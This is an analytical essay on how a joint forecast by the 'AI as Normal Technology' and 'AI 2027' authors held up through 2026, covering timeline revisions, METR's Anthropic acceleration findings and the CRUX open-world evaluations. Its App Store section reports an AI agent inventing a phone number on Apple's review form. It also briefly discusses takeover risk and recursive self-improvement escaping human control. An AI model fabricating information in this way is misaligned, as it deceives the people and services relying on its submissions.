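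Within about six months, two of the signatories had accepted evidence against a sentence they had signed, but only for certain kinds of tasks, so the sentence may still hold for most work. The larger claim, that AI remains normal before strong AGI, has held up better. Kapoor and Narayanan reported that month that the journalist Derek Thompson, who disagrees with them about AI's risks, thought the economy so far fitted their view. American growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate. These figures don't look like the start of a sudden transformation, though national averages may not show problems in one group, such as people looking for their first job.

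The signatories expected that in early 2029 AI would still not be discovering new science independently. The mathematical results of autumn 2026 are the hardest to judge against that expectation. Whether the proofs for the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis contradict it depends on what "independently" means, since people directed the work on the first and chose the approach to the second. It also depends on whether the doubts about the computer-checked code turn out to matter. Mathematics may not count as science in the intended sense either, since it doesn't require experiments.

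Both sides can fit the proofs into their own account, so the proofs can't do much to decide between them. Kapoor and Narayanan had argued that AI would struggle most with knowledge that requires experiments on people or organizations, such as testing drugs or economic policies, and mathematics doesn't require such experiments. *AI 2027* had singled out mathematics and coding as areas where training already worked well, because a computer can check the answer. But the joint forecast didn't exempt mathematics. If OpenAI or another company produces such a proof in 2027 without anyone choosing the approach, all the signatories will have been wrong, although some expected AI to move much faster than others did.

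Agreement between opponents is a good sign that something is true when the opponents would make different mistakes. Two camps that look at the same trends and read the same papers may well make the same mistakes. In FRI's 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters disagreed about AI, yet both underestimated all four of the results that FRI later checked. The signatories also looked for statements they could all accept, and such statements tend to stay close to what everyone already expects.

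Kokotajlo may be a partial exception. In 2021 he wrote a scenario for the years up to 2026. Kapoor and Narayanan called its technical predictions "eerily accurate" but thought it got the social effects mostly wrong, which he conceded. If the same pattern holds, the joint forecasts about jobs and the pace of adoption deserve more trust where they draw on Kapoor and Narayanan's historical examples, and the forecasts about what AI can do deserve more trust where they rest on Kokotajlo's dates. On independent discovery and long unaided work, he agreed to a more cautious position than that of *AI 2027*, which he helped to write and in which AI systems are running most of OpenBrain's research by June 2027.

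## What both author teams did after the joint statement

Nobody who signed the joint statement seems to have said that it changed their view of where AI is heading. A year later, the two teams were much further apart than when they signed, because the *AI 2027* team had come to expect AI systems to take over AI research during 2027. That team explained each revision of its forecasts in public, so readers can check whether Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments influenced the changes.

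### How the AI 2027 authors' dates moved

| When | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Larsen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Strong AGI | 2028 | 2031 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | Strong AGI | 2030 | 2035 | 2033 |
| Early 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | Not given |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid 2028 | Mid 2030 | Not given |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 | Not given |

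The milestones differ between rows. An automated coder exists once an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. A superhuman AI researcher exists once a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Both should arrive before strong AGI, so part of the apparent change between rows comes from the team choosing an easier target. But the forecasts did change direction. In April 2026 the team also moved up, by about a year and a half, its median dates for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is close to strong AGI.

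The statement that Asterisk published attributes the later dates in the team's November 2025 forecast only to events since April and improvements to the team's forecasting model. Some newspapers reported the change as a retreat. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the team, which publishes as AI Futures Project, complained of substantial errors in these articles.

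In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on measurable quantities was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised this to about 75%, and by August they thought it was between 70% and 90%, depending on which quantities they counted. Their biggest miss was on how much the public would care about AI. The scenario also had the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which had not happened. Both misses concern society's response, which Narayanan and Kapoor had also thought was the weakest part of Kokotajlo's earlier scenario.

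AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) bases its earlier dates mostly on METR's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that an AI system can complete at a given success rate. New models had continued the fast trend, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. The model Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed Kokotajlo, so he decided that coding would be automated once AI could do year-long tasks 80% of the time, rather than three-year tasks. At one doubling every four months, this change accounts for about six months, roughly a third of his revision, and it rests on his judgement of a single model. The team also cited the fast-growing revenue of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and the confidence of company researchers it respects.

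By August the team was less happy with time horizons, since nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would have. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) therefore gave most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. They extrapolated uplift minus one, which is the part that AI adds. Kokotajlo estimated that current uplift is 2, that the added part doubles every five months, and that an automated coder would have an uplift of 20. On these estimates, the added part grows from 1 to 19 in about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so an automated coder would arrive in spring 2028.

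The result is sensitive to the first number. Anthropic's employees had reported an uplift of 4 in a survey, while a METR study had found between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low. If the true figure were 1.04, the same calculation would give spring 2030. The AI Futures Project was somewhat reassured that uplift, revenue and time horizons all gave similar dates, though all three depend on the team's own estimates.

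Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments are nearly absent from these explanations. The closest is Lifland's adjustment for a shortage of good training data, which he thought might slow progress a little. He presented it as a gap in his model and did not mention the other team. In the same update, Lifland's team decided that its forecasts would assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. That assumption excludes any delay that governments or companies choose, and Narayanan and Kapoor think such choices will do much to keep AI normal.

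### The November revision

The largest revision came from METR's findings, published on 5 November, about how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic had given METR staff access to internal data and let them interview researchers. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by any factor from 1.3 to 3, and it guessed that "perhaps ≈80%" of the acceleration was due to AI.

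Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which matches 2^0.8. Applying the same exponent to the ends of METR's range gives 1.2 and 2.4. Even the most aggressive of their previous forecasts, made less than three months earlier, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They estimated that Anthropic was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

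All of the update's authors now thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed AI progress. In August, Kokotajlo had expected this soonest, with a 50% chance before 2029. Their simple extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, gave February 2027. They warned that they had written quickly and might have made modelling errors, but thought such errors were very unlikely to undermine the conclusion.

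Outsiders can see little of the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of it had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help competitors go faster. Anthropic also has a reason to make its progress look fast because it is preparing to sell shares to the public, although METR reached its conclusions independently.

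Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but was writing for himself, described two sceptical responses in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026). One was that the public version lacks empirical rigour. The other was that Anthropic's spending on computing power was growing even faster than its models' capabilities, which might explain the gains without much help from AI researchers.

Naam raises another objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He looked at how OpenAI and Google use AI internally and found that it completes far shorter tasks in real work than in tests. From June to October, the length of task that AI could handle inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than either the *AI 2027* scenario or METR's trend would predict. Naam had little comparable data from Anthropic, so his evidence and METR's are mostly about different companies and could both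 be right.

The METR findings persuaded some writers who worry about AI more than others. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz estimated the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and thought some people were treating a possibility as the expected outcome. He also reported that Paul Christiano, who had once bet against Yudkowsky on the Mathematical Olympiad, now thought an AI takeover was possible within six to twelve months and wanted a pause.

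After the revision, Lifland and colleagues would probably no longer endorse the joint forecast that strong AGI would not arrive before 2029. In November 2026, they put the chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Adding the probability for 2028 itself must put most of them near or above 50%. The new figures don't strictly contradict the joint forecast, because they assume no deliberate slowdown and the joint forecast didn't.

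Another point of agreement now looks less secure. The signatories had written that before strong AGI, research would speed up "but not dramatically so". Days before METR published, Anthropic told investors that it might soon meet its own policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". The company may not mean the same thing by "dramatically" as the signatories did.

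### Narayanan and Kapoor in 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor didn't change their main conclusion either, but they had more to say about recursive self-improvement. Before the joint statement, they had already admitted that such self-improvement would make their thesis more likely to be wrong, and the statement quotes that admission in a footnote.

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote at a machine learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) argued that the framework was correct and useful "unless and until" there was some discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. He thought people should take that possibility seriously, but that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. This is perhaps slightly more precise than the earlier admission, because he names the event that would end the framework's usefulness. He may have been answering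 critics such as Scott Alexander, or responding to companies that had begun to announce automated research as a goal.

In September, Anthropic published a chart of the share of its research tasks at different levels of automation. Lifland and colleagues later extrapolated from it and arrived at late 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. Narayanan had already argued that the chart didn't support such a conclusion, because delegating tasks, automating them, automating a whole process, making faster progress and improving recursively are different things, and one need not lead to the next.

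His first piece of evidence was software. A year earlier, people had expected that once AI could write nearly all code, output would surge and engineers would become obsolete. Many teams now use AI to write nearly all their code. They release software moderately faster, but it isn't clear that users are better off, and companies still need engineers. His second was that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has, by most measures, slowed down. AI might make this worse if everyone uses similar models and ends up with similar ideas. He then predicted that even complete automation of tasks would bring no sudden change, because machines can do the work people understand well enough to specify, but people would still have to do the work between tasks, which is hard to write down.

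This argument would also apply to the METR finding, since METR measured progress on well-specified tasks. It is difficult to refute in advance. If AI research at Anthropic doubled in speed again while people still did some of the unspecified work, Narayanan could say that the bottleneck remained, and Lifland could say that it mattered less each month. The software precedent is better evidence, but it concerns benefits to customers, and AI research has a more direct measure of success, which is the next model's capability.

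Narayanan and Kapoor do not seem to have replied to METR's findings by mid-November. According to their guide on AI as Normal Technology, they had planned to finish a book on their framework in late 2026, which may include a full response.

The two teams have moved somewhat closer on policy. Narayanan wrote that human bottlenecks are good because they keep people in control, and that this control could break down under "full RSI", a closed loop in which AI improves AI without human involvement. He called regulating this loop more important and more tractable than limiting computing power. Lifland and colleagues also see the closed loop as dangerous, but they want an industry-wide pause well before it, followed by an international agreement. Ball, who disagrees with much of the alarm, also supports laws that keep people in practical control of how companies build successor AI systems. All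 three positions go beyond the joint statement's eleventh point, which asked governments only to watch for a secret intelligence explosion.

### The promised metrics and CRUX

The joint statement ended with the signatories saying they were working together on metrics to show which of the two futures was coming. The two teams do not seem to have published any joint metrics by November 2026. The *AI 2027* team has published its own, including coding uplift and the pace of progress relative to its scenario. Narayanan and Kapoor have focused on a different kind of test.

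They and 16 others described this kind of test in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) and launched a project called CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations) to run such tests regularly. In an open-world evaluation, researchers give an AI agent one long, messy, real task, help it past obstacles unrelated to the ability under test, and then read through the record of what it did. Benchmarks instead use many short, precisely specified tasks that a computer can grade.

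The team includes people from universities, Microsoft Research, the British government's AI Security Institute and the Georgetown centre that hosted the workshop behind the joint statement. The online version of *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* says that they have a range of expectations about AI's future, but none of the *AI 2027* authors is among them. The paper's lead authors and contacts are all at Princeton, and CRUX's stated aims don't require members to say in advance what result would change their minds. CRUX is best described as a broad research team led by one side of the argument. It may still produce evidence that the other side accepts, but nobody from that side helped choose the tasks.

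### An app in the App Store

For the first experiment, the team asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. They mainly wanted to know if the agent could handle the steps other than programming: signing the app, putting a privacy policy on a web page, filling in Apple's forms and taking the app through review.

The agent succeeded, but a person had to intervene once because it had forgotten where to find the right credentials. Kapoor and colleagues consider this intervention avoidable. The whole run cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost about $25, and the rest went on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review. Without being asked, the agent changed its method to use fewer tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for.

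Its other mistake was inventing a phone number for Apple's review form. The app went live without a correction, but this was a small example of the dishonesty that the joint statement's signatories feared from a flight-booking agent. The team told Apple about the experiment four weeks before publishing and warned app stores to prepare for large numbers of automated submissions.

The success counts more against Narayanan's expectations than against Kokotajlo's, since it involved a real company's procedures and not a simulation of them. But the app was simple, and one success is little evidence of reliability. If someone started with no idea of the agent's success rate, a standard rule (add one to the successes and two to the attempts) would put it at two in three after this result, which would be too low for a human travel agent.

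### Two research questions

The team had said it would next test the automation of AI research, which is close to the centre of the dispute. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues reported the results in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original researchers rejected both results. A further run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome.

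Narayanan summarised the trouble as limitations in creativity, judgement and other areas. One would expect competent engineering but unacceptable research if the unspecified part of the work is the hard part. This pattern also fits *AI 2027*, where the AI systems of mid-2027 still depend on people for some research ideas. By the same rule as before, two failures in two attempts give an estimated success rate of one in four, so the results don't show that such agents always fail.

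The choice of judges is also a problem. Researchers who have already answered a question their own way may be hard on a different approach, but they may also be the only people who know the question well enough to notice what is wrong. A fairer test would mix the agents' papers with papers by human researchers who had the same question and the same amount of time, without telling the judges which were which.

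AI Futures Project member Brendan Halstead cited contrary evidence on research judgement. In early results from another group, P-Zero Research, the newer Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste, the ability to pick promising ideas and experiments. P-Zero used tasks with verifiable answers. Its results may differ from the CRUX study's because of the newer model or the kind of task, and the two teams would disagree about which matters more.

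### Could open-world tests settle anything between the teams?

There is a good case for running open-world tests every few months as benchmark scores rise. The teams disagree about how far those scores overstate AI's usefulness, and repeated tests would show whether the gap between scores and usefulness is closing. Open-world tests can also be less likely to underestimate agents, since a benchmark counts an agent as having failed even when it was only stuck on a CAPTCHA that a person could have solved for it.

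The difficulties are partly practical. Kapoor and colleagues list several, and the most serious for this purpose are these:

- The runs are few. An expensive test may happen once, and chance differences between runs can be larger than real differences between agents. The app cost about $1,000, and an earlier experiment in which Claude built a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a machine, cost around $20,000.
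- People must judge the results. Expert reviewers are scarce, the records can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, and human help can make it hard to tell who accomplished what.
- The tests age quickly. The internet changes, and an agent in a year's time may find last year's solution online. The models age too, and Anthropic had released a successor to Opus 4.8 by the end of the month in which the research study came out.

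The evaluations are also a poor test of the disagreement. An open-world evaluation measures the best that an agent can do with help, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor's main claim is that AI will be unreliable without help. They could accept every success on the list and keep their view. Kokotajlo's team could likewise accept every failure, because a failure shows only what the tested model couldn't do. Narayanan, who helped run CRUX, didn't treat its results as a crux when he criticised Anthropic's chart. He set them aside because the agents' limitations might soon disappear, and relied on his other arguments.

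For now, each team collects the kind of evidence it already trusted. The work could become an adversarial collaboration if both teams agreed on the tasks and wrote down what they would believe after each possible result, as FRI's participants did in 2023. A useful task might be a research question that agents must answer unaided ten times. Success would count against Narayanan's claim about reliability, and repeated failure by new models would count against Kokotajlo's predicted dates.

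### Responses to the statement and its use

The joint statement seems to have attracted little published criticism, and most of the recorded responses are comments from Asterisk's readers. One called it "exciting+admirable+valuable". Another was glad that it took away the argument that expert disagreement makes caution unnecessary.

A more critical reader thought the core question was whether the main obstacle to progress lies inside AI systems or in the world outside them. The reader asked what observable evidence in the next two or three years would most change each side's mind. The reader also asked Narayanan and Kapoor whether they really thought an AI system would need 10,000 examples, rather than ten, to learn complicated travel booking.

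The reader asked the other side whether AI would still count as normal technology if, by 2027, it handled 60–70% of the tasks in AI research while people still supplied the original ideas. The question is still relevant. McCandlish's account of METR's findings describes a similar situation, in which AI speeds up research but cannot make the most important contributions to training models by itself. Kokotajlo's team has in effect answered no, since it now expects the remaining human role to disappear within about a year. Narayanan answers yes, for as long as that role exists.

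The signatories also hoped to encourage legislation that made sense on either view. There is no clear sign that a legislature or government has used the statement, although officials could have read it without citing it. METR's later access to Anthropic showed outsiders how fast AI was speeding up AI research, as the statement's eighth and eleventh points had urged, but Anthropic arranged the access voluntarily and controlled what the public could see. McCandlish said the company began the process because it expected progress to accelerate, and he didn't mention the statement.
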